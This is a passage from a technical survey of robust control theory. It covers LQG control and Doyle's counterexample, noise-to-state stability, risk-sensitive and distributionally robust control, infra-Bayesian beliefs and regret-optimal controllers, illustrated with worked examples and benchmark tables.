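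The variance s of the estimation error changes at the rate σ² + L²r − 2Ls. Plant noise adds σ², and correcting the estimate with gain L adds L²r from sensor noise while removing 2Ls of the existing variance. The steady-state variance is smallest at L = σ/√r, where s = σ√r.

If both noises have intensity 1, the filter gain L and the error variance s are both 1. With a better sensor, whose noise intensity r is 0.01, the filter weights its measurements more heavily, so L = 10 and s = 0.1. The design tolerates moderate errors in the noise statistics. When both intensities are 1, an engineer who overestimates the ratio of plant noise to sensor noise by a factor of four would choose L = 2 instead of 1, and the error variance would rise by 25 percent.

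The best controller is u = −x̂, with the same gain of 1 as before. By the separation principle, the engineer can design the filter and the feedback separately and then connect them, whereas in H-infinity control the two designs interact. The principle holds here because the agent knows its own action, so the action cancels out of the estimation error. The average of x² also equals the average of x̂² plus s, and the feedback gain affects only the first term. The total average cost is σ² + σ√r, which is 2 when both noises have intensity 1 and 1.1 with the better sensor.

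For plants with many state variables, the engineer solves one Riccati equation for the feedback and another for the filter. Both are routine computations, which helped make LQG control popular.

### Doyle's counterexample

The separation principle assumes that the filter has a correct model of the plant. Engineers measure tolerance to model errors partly by the gain margin, the factor by which the plant's response to the action can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. *Robustness results in LQG based multivariable control designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications for piloted aircraft that require such margins to cover modelling errors, wear and faulty maintenance.

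How much margin does LQG control guarantee? Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in a three-word abstract: "There are none." His plant has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The agent measures only x₁, with sensor noise of intensity 1, and it minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two Riccati equations gives the feedback u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ²), where σ² is the intensity of w. The filter corrects both estimates with this same gain. With q = σ² = 60, both f and d equal 10.

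Now suppose that the real plant responds to the action m times as strongly as the model, and the filter doesn't know this. The closed loop has four state variables, two in the plant and two in the filter, and a polynomial of degree four determines whether it is stable. Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The last two are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

With d = f = 10 they are 16 + 200(m − 1) and 1 + 100(1 − m). The second becomes negative once m exceeds 1.01, so a rise of just over 1 percent in the plant's gain destabilizes the loop. At m = 1.02 the error doubles about every 16 units of time. A fall in gain of about 7 percent also destabilizes the loop.

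Raising q and σ² makes this worse. When both are 10,000, the loop can tolerate an increase in gain of only about 0.01 percent. Doyle points out that designers had often seen a low penalty on control effort and a high assumed noise level as ways to improve a loop. He advises LQG designers to test the margins of each design, as designers using older methods already did.

### Replies to the counterexample

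The trouble comes from combining the filter with the feedback. If the agent could measure both states of Doyle's plant, the same feedback with f = 10 would keep the loop stable for every m above 0.2. Lehtomaki and colleagues derive the general result for state feedback, which is that the loop stays stable if the plant's gain is anywhere from half its modelled value to infinity, or if its phase shifts by up to 60 degrees either way. The MIT lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* give mild conditions for guaranteed robustness: positive weights on the state and the action, and no cross-terms between them in the cost.

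The running example with an added drift, dx/dt = ax + mu + w, shows where the factor of one half comes from. The best gain for m = 1 is a + √(a² + 1), so the loop is stable when m exceeds a/(a + √(a² + 1)). This threshold is 0 when there is no drift and approaches 1/2 as a grows.

The guarantee has gaps even with full measurement. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that in plants with several actions, the margins can become arbitrarily small if the cost includes products of different actions. The guarantee also doesn't cover losing more than half the gain, which can matter in practice. They mention a study of the Trident submarine's depth-keeping controller in which one of two actuators reached its limit and the loop became unstable.

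The Kalman filter has a matching guarantee, but both guarantees apply at points inside the controller. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the full loop keeps the margins if the filter has the correct model of the altered plant. In Doyle's example, a filter given the new value of m would keep the loop stable for every m above 0.2. This is little help in practice, because the errors that cause trouble are the ones missing from the model.

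A more practical reply is to choose the noise levels and cost weights for robustness. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, and engineers developed this into loop transfer recovery. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* calls it a heuristic remedy, in which the designer artificially raises a noise level or a cost weight until the loop behaves like one with full state feedback. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (Mahinzaeim and Mehran, 2025) quotes a remark by Dorato that by 1987 the method was one of the most common techniques for robust design of plants with several inputs and outputs.

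In Doyle's plant, raising the noise level alone makes the loop less tolerant of gain errors, as the figures above show. The designer also has to change where the modelled noise enters, because w acts on both states in Doyle's model, whereas an error in the plant's gain acts only on x₂. If the designer keeps f = 10 and designs the filter for fictitious noise of intensity 60 that enters x₂ alone, the loop tolerates a rise in gain of about 13 percent. With an intensity of one million, it tolerates any gain up to 3.1 times the modelled value.

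The fictitious noise makes the controller react strongly to its sensor. With fictitious noise of one million, fast sensor noise moves the action about 55 times as much as in Doyle's original design. Mahinzaeim and Mehran write that designers therefore usually settle for partial recovery and accept weaker rejection of slow disturbances. They add that full recovery generally requires a plant that does not at first respond in the wrong direction.

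Loop transfer recovery also weakens the original case for LQG control, which was that the agent measures the noise and makes the best use of the measurements. A designer who enters an intensity of one million for noise whose real intensity is 60 is using the intensity as a tuning parameter rather than a measured quantity, much as an H-infinity designer uses frequency weights.

Engineers still disagree about how much the counterexample matters. On the web page *You are not fair with LQG!*, the textbook writers Sigurd Skogestad and Ian Postlethwaite respond to a reader, Carl-Fredrik Lindberg. In their book, LQG control did poorly on a plant that first responds in the wrong direction, and Lindberg sent them an LQG design that seemed to do well. They conceded that a good engineer can probably make any method work on a plant with one input and one output, but they still found LQG weights harder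 to choose than those of other methods. They added in a 2005 correction that Lindberg's design improved the response to changes in the target, but that its feedback part was identical to theirs, so its robustness and disturbance rejection were still poor.

Skogestad has more recently questioned how widely Doyle's example generalizes, since noise that enters both states together is unusual. With such noise, no choice of weights gives the example a good margin. The gains d and f are never below 4, so a rise in plant gain of more than 1/16, or 6.25 percent, always destabilizes the loop. The more usual assumption, that noise enters only where the action does, allows recovery but does not give good margins by itself. With q = σ² = 1, the loop tolerates a rise of only 8 percent. Doyle also stated that stable plants without wrong-way responses can have arbitrarily small margins, but his note does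 not include an example.

The counterexample therefore rules out any general guarantee, so a designer has to check robustness separately. A typical LQG design may still be robust.

### Noise of unknown size

For nonlinear plants, the engineer faces a harder problem than choosing weights, because the best action generally depends on the noise strength σ². The noise contributes (σ²/2)V″(x) to the equation for λ above. When V is quadratic, as in LQG control, V″ is constant, so the noise adds a constant to the cost and does not affect the best action. For a nonlinear plant, V″ generally varies with x. Deng, Krstic and Williams (2001), in *Stabilization of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise of Unknown Covariance*, argue that the problem was overlooked for decades because it does not arise for linear plants.

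The ISS bound from the first section says the state ends within a distance of the target set by the largest disturbance. Under Gaussian noise the largest disturbance is infinite, so the bound allows any state. We can approximate white noise of unit intensity by a push that takes a new random value every 0.01 units of time. Each value has a standard deviation of 10, and the largest over 100 units of time is typically about 40, so the ISS bound for the k = 1 agent is also about 40. If the push changes every 0.0001 units, the approximation is better, but the bound grows to about 500. The state behaves almost identically in both cases and spends 99.5 percent of its time within 2 of the target.

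The bound is useless because it depends on the size of the largest push and ignores that successive pushes mostly cancel. *pth moment noise-to-state stability of stochastic differential equations with persistent noise* (Mateos-Núñez and Cortés, 2015) also gives a technical reason why ISS does not cover this case. The accumulated effect of an ISS disturbance is a path of finite length over any finite period, while accumulated white noise follows a path of infinite length.

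Deng and colleagues replace the size of the noise with the size of its covariance, the matrix that describes how strong the noise is in each direction. They write the plant as

dx = f(x)dt + h(x)Σ(t)dB,

where B is standard Brownian motion (accumulated white noise of unit intensity) and Σ(t) scales it. The covariance is ΣΣᵀ. The designer knows f and h but does not know Σ, which may change over time and has no known upper limit. It plays the part that the disturbance plays in ISS.

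The property they aim for is noise-to-state stability, or NSS. In their paper the bound applies to an average: the expected value of some increasing function of the state stays below a fading effect of the starting point plus an increasing function of the largest covariance. Later work usually states NSS as a probability. Lu, Fang and colleagues, in *Noise-to-state Exponentially Stabilizing (state, input)-disturbed CSTRs with Non-vanishing noise*, give it in this form: for every ε above zero there are functions β and γ such that, at each time t,

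|x(t)| < β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest norm of ΣΣᵀ up to time t)

with probability at least 1 − ε. The function β fades with time, and γ is zero when there is no noise. Both may depend on ε.

In the running example the bound is explicit. The state has a normal distribution with mean exp(−kt)x(0) and a variance of at most σ²/(2k), where σ² is now the largest noise intensity so far. With probability at least 1 − ε,

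|x(t)| ≤ exp(−kt)|x(0)| + z√(σ²/(2k)),

where z is 1.96 for ε = 5 percent, 2.58 for 1 percent and 3.29 for 0.1 percent. For k = 1 and σ² = 1, the second term is about 1.39, 1.82 and 2.33. Quadrupling the noise intensity doubles the distance, and the agent needs no estimate of σ² for any of this to hold.

### Stochastic ISS

Many plants face both noise and a steadier push. Deng and colleagues contrast their concept with the stochastic ISS that Tsinias introduced, in which the plant has one random and one deterministic disturbance and the bound depends on the size of the deterministic one. If the running example also has a push d(t) whose size never exceeds 1, the bound on |x(t)| gains a third term, (largest |d|)/k. For k = 2, σ² = 1 and ε = 5 percent, the state eventually lies within 0.5 + 0.98 = 1.48 of the target with probability at least 95 percent for any such d.

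Mateos-Núñez and Cortés describe a more general version, practical stochastic ISS, in which an input can affect both the plant's average motion and the strength of its noise. The bound holds in probability and includes a constant for noise that never dies out. When the input affects only the covariance, this version corresponds to NSS. An engineer can therefore choose between the two based on whether the size of a push or the strength of the noise is unknown.

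### The Lyapunov condition

Engineers can seldom solve a nonlinear plant explicitly, so they prove NSS with a Lyapunov function V(x), which measures how far the state is from the target and works somewhat like stored energy. In a random plant its expected rate of change is

LV = V′(x)f(x) + ½V″(x)h(x)²σ²,

written here for a single state variable. The second part comes from the curvature of V, as in the equation for λ. The plant is NSS if V lies between two increasing functions of |x| and

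LV ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(σ),

where α and γ are zero at zero and increase without limit. Far from the target the first term dominates and V falls on average. Near the target the noise can push V up.

With V = x², the running example's balance of feedback and noise from the first section becomes LV = −2kx² + σ², and integrating gives

average of x(t)² ≤ exp(−2kt)x(0)² + σ²/(2k).

By Markov's inequality, the chance of being more than r from the target is at most the average of x² divided by r². With k = 1 and σ² = 1, this gives a 95 percent distance of 3.16, while the true value is 1.39. The method is imprecise, but it also works for plants whose equations nobody can solve.

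A plant can satisfy a bound in probability while the average of x² grows without limit. This happens in dx = −x dt + √3 x dB, where the noise is proportional to the state. Almost every path shrinks to zero, and the median of |x(t)| falls as exp(−2.5t), but the average of x² grows as exp(t) because rare paths become enormous before they shrink. Mateos-Núñez and Cortés accordingly define separate versions of NSS, one in probability and one for the average of |x|ᵖ, and note that the power p matters only for the second.

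Deng and colleagues also give an explicit formula that turns a suitable Lyapunov function into a feedback controller that makes the plant NSS. For an important class of nonlinear plants, they construct such a function from fourth powers of the state variables, because the curvature term makes squares unsuitable. Their controller also solves a game in which the disturbance is still random, but an opponent controls its strength by choosing the noise covariance and is penalized for making the covariance large.

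If the noise vanishes at the target, an agent can sometimes converge to the target instead of only staying near it. In a simulated example, an adaptive controller estimates the noise strength as it runs and drives the state to zero, while a non-adaptive controller leaves a lasting error. The adaptive controller's estimate settles at about 2.5 when the true value is 4, so it succeeds without learning the noise strength correctly.

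Lu and colleagues apply the theory to holding a simulated chemical reactor at an unstable operating point of 344.6 kelvin. Every inflow, outflow, reaction rate and heat exchange fluctuates, and they model each fluctuation as independent white noise of unknown but limited strength. The controller cancels the plant's known dynamics and adds proportional feedback, without using noise statistics. The theory gives at least a 50 percent chance that the state lies within a distance of 6.1 × 10⁴ from the operating point under the weaker of two noise levels, and within 1.1 × 10⁵ under the stronger. Internal energy accounts for most of this distance, and the two bounds are about 0.8 and 1.4 percent of the reactor's internal energy at the operating point. Because the simulated noise follows the same model, the result does not test whether fluctuations in a real reactor are independent. Lu and colleagues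 acknowledge that the controller is not very robust to errors in the plant model, and suggest a higher gain at a higher cost.

### A bound for each moment and a bound for all time

NSS gives a probability for each moment separately. If the state lies within 1.39 of the target with 95 percent probability at every moment, it is outside that distance 5 percent of the time in the long run. Fang and Gao (2020) point out in *Time-domain boundedness of noise-to-state exponentially stable systems* that a bound at a fixed time gives little information about how long the state stays within the bound or what happens after it leaves.

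When noise acts in every direction, as in the running example, the long-run share of time the state spends in a region equals the region's steady-state probability. The steady-state distribution is normal, so the state has a positive probability of being farther from the target than any given distance. It therefore eventually crosses any bound, as noted in the first section. The table shows the average time this takes for k = 1 and unit noise, starting at the target.

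| Distance from target | Chance of being farther away at a given moment | Average time until the state first gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 percent | 27 |
| 3 | 0.0022 percent | 2,600 |
| 4 | 0.0000015 percent | 2 million |

Fang and Gao prove a lower bound on the share of time the state spends near the target for a broad class of NSS plants, including some where noise does not act in every direction. The bound holds for almost every path, so the state keeps returning after each escape. It can be very loose. For the k = 1 agent, it guarantees that the state is within 2 of the target at least 40 percent of the time, but the true share is 99.5 percent.

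Whether an eventual escape matters depends on the plant and on how long it has to run. A thermostat that is off by 2 once in 27 units of time does little harm, but a reactor that explodes at 2 is destroyed the first time it gets there. Raising the gain to k = 2 increases the average wait from 27 to about 500 units of time and raises the average cost by 25 percent. An LQG controller would not choose the higher gain, because its quadratic cost adds no penalty for crossing a limit. A risk-sensitive cost penalizes large losses more heavily and can favour the higher gain.

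## Models between noise and opponent

Risk-sensitive control treats the disturbance as random, but it also connects the stochastic and worst-case models. As its risk parameter rises, the best controller moves from the LQG design towards the H-infinity design, and each value of the parameter corresponds to a game against an opponent. Other intermediate models use sets of probability distributions or change the standard against which the agent measures its cost.

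### Risk-sensitive control

Where LQG control minimizes the expected total cost C, risk-sensitive control minimizes

(2/θ) log E exp((θ/2)C),

where E is the average over the noise and a positive θ expresses aversion to risk. The exponential gives the highest costs the most weight, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of cost. For small θ the expression is approximately the mean of C plus θ/4 times its variance, so LQG control is the limit as θ approaches zero.

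In the running example, dx/dt = u + w, let w be white noise of unit intensity. The k = 1 agent has a mean total cost of 100 over 100 units of time, with a standard deviation of about 14. The k = 2 agent has a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 12.5. A risk-averse agent might accept a higher mean for a smaller spread, but few would accept this trade for the spread alone.

The best controller follows from the equation for LQG control with one extra term. Let the noise have intensity s. Over a short time dt the noise changes the future cost V by a random amount with variance sV′(x)² dt, and the agent charges itself θ/4 for each unit of variance. The long-run risk-sensitive cost per unit of time, λ, therefore satisfies

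λ = min over u of [x² + u² + V′(x)u + (s/2)V″(x) + (θs/4)V′(x)²].

With V = Px², the best action is u = −Px. The terms in x² cancel if

1 − P² + θsP² = 0, so P = 1/√(1 − θs),

and what remains is λ = sP. This is the Riccati equation of the H-infinity game with θs in place of 1/γ². At θs = 3/4, which corresponds to γ² = 4/3, the controller is again u = −2x.

David Jacobson found the connection between exponential costs and differential games in 1973. Peter Whittle extended the theory to noisy measurements in 1981, and Keith Glover and John Doyle linked it to H-infinity control in 1988. *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (2014) gives the same substitution for scalar plants in games with very many players. For plants with several state variables, the Riccati equation in *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games* (2012) subtracts the noise covariance, divided by a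 risk parameter, from the matrix that describes how strongly the action moves the state, so noise has the same effect as reduced control authority.

The correspondence also holds for controllers that are not optimal. For an agent with a fixed gain k, the risk-sensitive cost per unit of time is finite only if θs(1 + 1/k²) is at most 1. Since 1 + 1/k² is the agent's worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy, this is the same as requiring the worst-case cost to be at most γ². At θs = 3/4, the agent with k = 1 does not meet this condition, because 2 × 3/4 is more than 1. Its average cost is modest, but the probability of a long excursion from the target falls more slowly than the exponential of the excursion's cost grows, so the average of the exponential is infinite.

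When θs reaches 1, every controller fails in this way. A negative θ makes the agent risk-seeking. At θs = −3 the gain is 0.5, and the agent saves effort because the noise alone might bring the state back.

Unlike in LQG control, the best gain now depends on the noise intensity. If θ stays fixed and the noise intensity doubles, taking θs from 3/8 to 3/4, the gain rises from about 1.26 to 2. Noise that the agent adds to its own action can be an exception. Engineers add such noise on purpose, for instance to detect an attacker who replays old sensor readings, which would not carry the trace of the added noise. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, proves that the added noise leaves the best gain unchanged if the cost counts the applied action. The remaining risk-sensitive cost then depends on how far the applied action lies from the best one,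 so the agent should centre its random actions on the best action. If the cost counts only the intended action, the gain changes.

### An opponent who changes the odds

The correspondence rests on a general fact about exponential averages. For any cost C, any probability distribution μ and any a > 0,

(1/a) log E_μ exp(aC) = max over ν of [E_ν C − (1/a) R(ν‖μ)].

The right side describes an opponent who replaces μ with a distribution ν and incurs a penalty that depends on the relative entropy R(ν‖μ), the average under ν of the logarithm of ν/μ. The relative entropy is zero if the opponent changes nothing and infinite if ν gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under μ. The opponent does best by multiplying each outcome's probability under μ by exp(aC) and rescaling the total to 1. Petersen's *Minimax LQG Control* (2006) gives a short proof.

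Suppose a gamble loses 100 with probability 1 percent and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is 1. With a = 0.05, the left side is about 18. On the right side, the opponent raises the probability of the loss to 60 percent, which makes the average loss 60. Subtracting the penalty of about 42 for this change again gives about 18. A risk-averse agent with the correct distribution and a risk-neutral agent who fears this opponent therefore assign the same value to the gamble.

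In the running example, the opponent's best strategy is to add a push w to the noise. Over a time dt, white noise of intensity s moves the state by a normally distributed amount with variance s dt. The push shifts the mean by w dt, which gives a relative entropy of w² dt/(2s). With a = θ/2, the opponent's penalty is 2/θ per unit of relative entropy, or 1/(θs) per unit of w² dt, which is the energy penalty γ² from the H-infinity game. At θs = 3/4, the push is again w = 1.5x.

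In continuous time, an opponent limited by relative entropy cannot also change the noise intensity. The agent could measure the intensity exactly from an arbitrarily short record, so any change has infinite relative entropy. Noise-to-state stability protects against such changes, and a relative-entropy opponent therefore cannot replace one who controls the covariance.

In discrete time, the opponent can change the noise's intensity within a limit on relative entropy, and this can raise the average loss more than shifting the mean. In an example of Petersen's, the loss is half the square of a standard normal variable, and the opponent may change the distribution by a relative entropy of at most 0.5. Shifting the mean by 1 reaches that limit and raises the average loss from 0.5 to 1. Increasing the variance to about 3.1 instead raises it to about 1.57.

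Limiting the opponent's relative entropy, instead of penalizing it, leads to the same controllers. Suppose the opponent in the running example, with s = 1, may use at most 1.125 units of relative entropy per unit of time. The best gain is then 2, and the worst-case average cost is 5 per unit of time, compared with about 6.3 for the agent with k = 1. Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis developed this approach in control theory. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics, where the decision maker might be a central bank that doubts its own model.

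In Petersen's version the limit can grow with the state and the action, so the set also covers errors in the plant model. His simulated plant has two state variables, noisy measurements and an actuator that may deliver anything from half to one and a half times the ordered action. The standard LQG controller has a slightly lower cost than the minimax controller when the actuator works as modelled, but the minimax controller does much better over the whole range of errors. The method addresses the kind of error in Doyle's counterexample without switching to a worst-case disturbance. The designer can still find an exact solution when the measurements are noisy, which Petersen calls the main advantage over older limits on the energy of the disturbance.

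### Ambiguity sets

The relative-entropy limit defines an ambiguity set, the set of distributions that may govern the disturbance. A set with one member gives the stochastic model, and a set with every distribution on the allowed disturbances gives the worst-case model. The designer usually picks a nominal distribution from data and includes every distribution within some distance of it.

The choice of distance determines which gusts the opponent can use. Suppose an engineer has recorded 100 gusts, the strongest of which was 2, and uses the record as the nominal distribution. Relative entropy lets the opponent change how often each recorded gust occurs, but it becomes infinite if the opponent gives any probability to a gust of 2.1. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far one has to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributional Robustness in Output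 Feedback Regret-Optimal Control* (Yan and Scherer, 2025) uses the common version, which is the square root of the average squared distance moved, when the probability is moved in the way that makes this average smallest. Moving 1 percent of the probability from 2 to 2.1 gives a distance of 0.01, so a set with at least that radius allows a gust that is not in the record.

In the running example, the nominal distribution is unit white noise. The set contains every steady random disturbance made by adding to this noise a push with average power of at most 0.25, even if the push depends on the noise. This is a Wasserstein set with radius 0.5, measured per unit of time. Among controllers of the form u = −kx, the one with the lowest worst average cost has k = √2, about 1.41, which is also the gain of the H-infinity game at γ² = 2. This controller's worst average cost is 2.25, compared with 2.40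 for k = 1 and 2.38 for k = 2. The worst disturbance for this controller has four times the nominal power at the lowest frequencies and close to the nominal power at high ones.

Other sets limit only the mean and covariance of the disturbances. This is often enough, because with a linear plant and a quadratic cost, the expected cost of a linear controller depends only on those two quantities. Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, allow any mean and any covariance within given distances of nominal values. The disturbances may be correlated over time and need not be Gaussian.

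### Sets as beliefs

Designers introduce ambiguity sets because their data are limited, but another tradition starts from the choices people make. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution supports both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse.

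*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule that fits these choices. The person holds a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by its lowest expected value over the set. If black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if following this rule. Under the distinctive axiom, a liking for hedges, a person who is indifferent between two bets considers a mixture of them at least as good as either one.

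Under this rule, new information can make a person drop a plan for no good reason. Suppose the person will be told whether the ball is yellow before betting on red or black, and that yellow pays either way. Beforehand, they plan to choose black, because the rule favors "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". On hearing that the ball is not yellow, they update every distribution in the set. Black's probability now lies between 0 and 2/3, and red's between 1/3 and 1. The person switches to red because its lowest probability is higher, although nothing they learned made the original plan unwise.

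The AI alignment theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel fix this problem in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning they began to publish in 2020. For each distribution, their agent also records how probable that distribution made the observation and how much value the agent would have expected in the cases that did not happen. If black has probability b, yellow has probability 2/3 − b and contributes that much value. Choosing black is then worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 under every distribution, while choosing red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore chooses black, as it had planned.

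Their motive is that an ordinary Bayesian agent needs to give the true environment some probability from the start, which is implausible when the environment is far more complicated than the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of environments. It may state that pushes have an average power of at most 1 and leave everything else open. The agent can also spread probability over several such hypotheses. In the running example, suppose that it puts probability p on this one and 1 − p on unit white noise, and has to fix its gain in advance. It then minimizes

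(1 − p)(1 + k²)/(2k) + p(1 + 1/k²).

The best gain is about 1.17 for p = 0.1 and about 1.80 for p = 0.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Depending on p, an agent with this belief can arrive at any design between LQG and H-infinity. It still has to justify its choice of p, just as a Bayesian has to justify a prior.

### Regret against a clairvoyant controller

Planning for the worst case over a large set of disturbances makes an agent cautious even where caution doesn't help. Some disturbances cause high loss under every controller, and a worst-case designer concentrates on them. Regret is the agent's loss minus that of a better-informed comparator, so it excludes the loss that no controller could avoid.

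Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, compare the agent with a clairvoyant controller that knows the entire disturbance in advance. They minimize the largest difference between the two costs per unit of disturbance energy. In the running example the clairvoyant controller is

u(t) = −x(t) − ∫ exp(−τ) w(t + τ) dτ,

with the integral over all future times. It corrects the present error as the LQG controller does and also begins to counter pushes that have not arrived yet. Against an oscillation of frequency ω it has a cost of 1/(1 + ω²) per unit of energy, and under unit white noise its average cost is 0.5, half the best figure for a controller that cannot see the future.

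No real controller can compute that integral. The LQG controller leaves it out, which is correct if the future is white noise. The regret-optimal controller replaces it with the best stand-in that it can build from past and present disturbances. In the running example this is half the present push:

u = −x − w/2.

The agent can recover w from the motion of the state. Its cost now exceeds the clairvoyant cost by exactly 0.25 per unit of energy at every frequency, and no controller, linear or not, has a smaller worst-case regret. The same rule appeared in the previous section for a random push whose correlation fades to 1/e after one unit of time, so this worst-case criterion happens to suit a disturbance of moderate persistence.

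One can also divide the two costs instead of subtracting them. In *Competitive Control*, Goel and Hassibi (2021) minimize the largest ratio of the agent's cost to the clairvoyant cost, which computer scientists call the competitive ratio. They turn this into an H-infinity problem on a plant with twice as many state variables. For a linearized Boeing 747 model the best ratio is 1.77, so their controller's cost is never more than 77 percent above the clairvoyant cost. In the running example the best ratio is 2, and the LQG controller u = −x already achieves it, with exactly twice the clairvoyant cost at every frequency.

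| Controller | Average cost under white noise | Worst cost per unit of energy | Worst regret per unit of energy | Worst ratio to clairvoyant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| u = −1.73x | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 4 |
| u = −2x | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 5 |
| u = −5x | 2.60 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 26 |
| u = −x − w/2 | no limit | 1.25 | 0.25 | no limit |
| Clairvoyant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

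Fast oscillations cost the clairvoyant controller almost nothing, so a small extra cost for another controller there makes the ratio of their costs enormous but barely changes the difference. White noise has power at all frequencies, so under it these small extra costs add up. The rule u = −x − w/2 passes half of the noise straight into the action and has an infinite average cost. Even a regret-optimal controller can therefore do very badly in the environment LQG control was designed for.

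### Measurements on benchmark plants

Sabag and colleagues computed the average cost under white noise and the worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy for three standard test models in discrete time: an aircraft (AC15), a helicopter (HE1) and a chemical reactor (REA1).

| Controller | AC15 average | AC15 worst case | HE1 average | HE1 worst case | REA1 average | REA1 worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
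| Clairvoyant | 7,290 | 1,460,000 | 0.40 | 89.9 | 51.8 | 2,050 |
| H2 | 16,100 | 2,720,000 | 1.09 | 311 | 262 | 14,600 |
| Regret-optimal | 18,800 | 2,280,000 | 71.9 | 161 | 3,380 | 5,300 |
| H-infinity | 1,410,000 | 2,190,000 | 131 | 131 | 4,400 | 4,360 |

On the aircraft model, H-infinity design lowers the worst case by about 20 percent compared with H2 design but makes the average cost about 88 times as high. The regret-optimal controller comes close to the better design on both measures, with an average cost 17 percent above the H2 figure and a worst case 4 percent above the H-infinity figure.

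The regret-optimal controller does less well on the other two models. Its average cost is about 66 times the H2 figure on the helicopter model and about 13 times on the reactor model. Its worst case is 22 or 23 percent above the H-infinity figure. Sabag and colleagues write that the controller generally comes close to the best value on both measures, but their table supports this only for the aircraft. Judging from the running example, the averages are probably so high because evening out the regret over all frequencies adds cost at frequencies where the H2 controller has almost none.

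The H-infinity figures are for the controller with the lowest possible worst case. Designers usually stop short of that limit, which in the running example removes almost all of the extra average cost. A designer could therefore probably avoid most of the 88-fold penalty on AC15 by accepting a slightly higher γ.

Sabag and colleagues also simulated the Boeing 747 model under three kinds of disturbance, with 30 trials for each. Under white noise, the H2 controller had the lowest cost and the regret-optimal controller was close to it. When they added a small constant push in the direction that raises the H2 controller's cost most, the regret-optimal controller had the lowest cost. With twice as much power in the constant push, the H-infinity controller had the lowest cost, and the regret-optimal controller was again close. An engineer who doesn't know how much of the disturbance is steady would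 have reason to choose the regret-optimal controller for this plant.

### What the comparator knows

A clairvoyant comparator uses information that no agent could learn. In the running example under unit white noise, the best causal controller has a regret of 0.5 per unit of time against this comparator because nobody can predict white noise. Several research programmes use a weaker comparator so that regret measures something the agent can reduce.

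Nonstochastic control, which Naman Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows any disturbance within a size limit. It measures the agent's regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best fixed controller from some class, chosen in hindsight. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, recount that regret at first grew with the square root of the running time T and that later work reduced this growth to the logarithm of T. At either rate, regret per unit of time goes to zero, so the agent eventually does as well on average as the best fixed controller.

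Goel and Hassibi object that the best fixed controller may perform poorly. Suppose the running example faces unit white noise half the time and a steady push of size 1 the other half. The best fixed gain is about 1.80, with an average cost of 1.24. A controller that used u = −x against the noise and u = −w against the steady push would average 1.0. An agent that learns to match the best fixed gain would still average about 0.24 more than this, however long it ran.

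In distributionally robust regret, the agent minimizes its worst expected regret over all distributions in an ambiguity set. Al Taha and Bitar keep the clairvoyant comparator. Their controller minimizes the average regret under the nominal distribution plus two penalties, one for uncertainty about the mean and one for uncertainty about the covariance. The penalty on the mean is the worst-case regret of Sabag and colleagues multiplied by the squared radius of the set of means. For rules of the form u = −kx in the running example, the best gain rises from 1 at radius zero to about 1.4 at radius 1, and approaches 1.73 as the radius grows.

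Yan and Scherer consider noisy measurements. Their comparator is given the whole disturbance and needs no measurements, so the regret also includes the loss caused by poor sensors.

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity*, measure regret against a controller that knows the true distribution of the disturbances but, like the agent, sees each disturbance only after it happens. They call this ex-ante regret, as opposed to ex-post regret, which is measured against a clairvoyant controller. The same unknown distribution governs every step, so past disturbances carry information about later ones. The best controller of the linear type they consider is the nominal LQG controller plus a correction proportional to the average of past disturbances.

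In the running example, suppose that the noise has an unknown mean m between −1 and 1. A controller that knew m would play u = −x − m. The nominal controller u = −x ignores the mean, so its ex-ante regret is m² per unit of time and can reach 100 over 100 units. After watching for a time t, an agent can estimate m with an error variance of 1/t, and its safest correction is to cancel a fraction t/(1 + t) of the estimate. The worst-case regret over 100 units then falls to ln 101, about 4.6. Against the clairvoyant comparator, the same agent's regret would be about 55, and the improvement from learning would be harder to see.

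Fiechtner and Blanchet tested their method on a simulated trader who has to sell a holding of shares without moving the price too far. The method had much lower worst-case regret than the nominal controller and than a controller that minimizes the worst expected cost over the same set. Its worst expected cost was only modestly higher than the cost-minimizing controller's. As the trading period grew, the method's corrections approached those of a trader who knew the distribution, while the cost-minimizing controller's did not.

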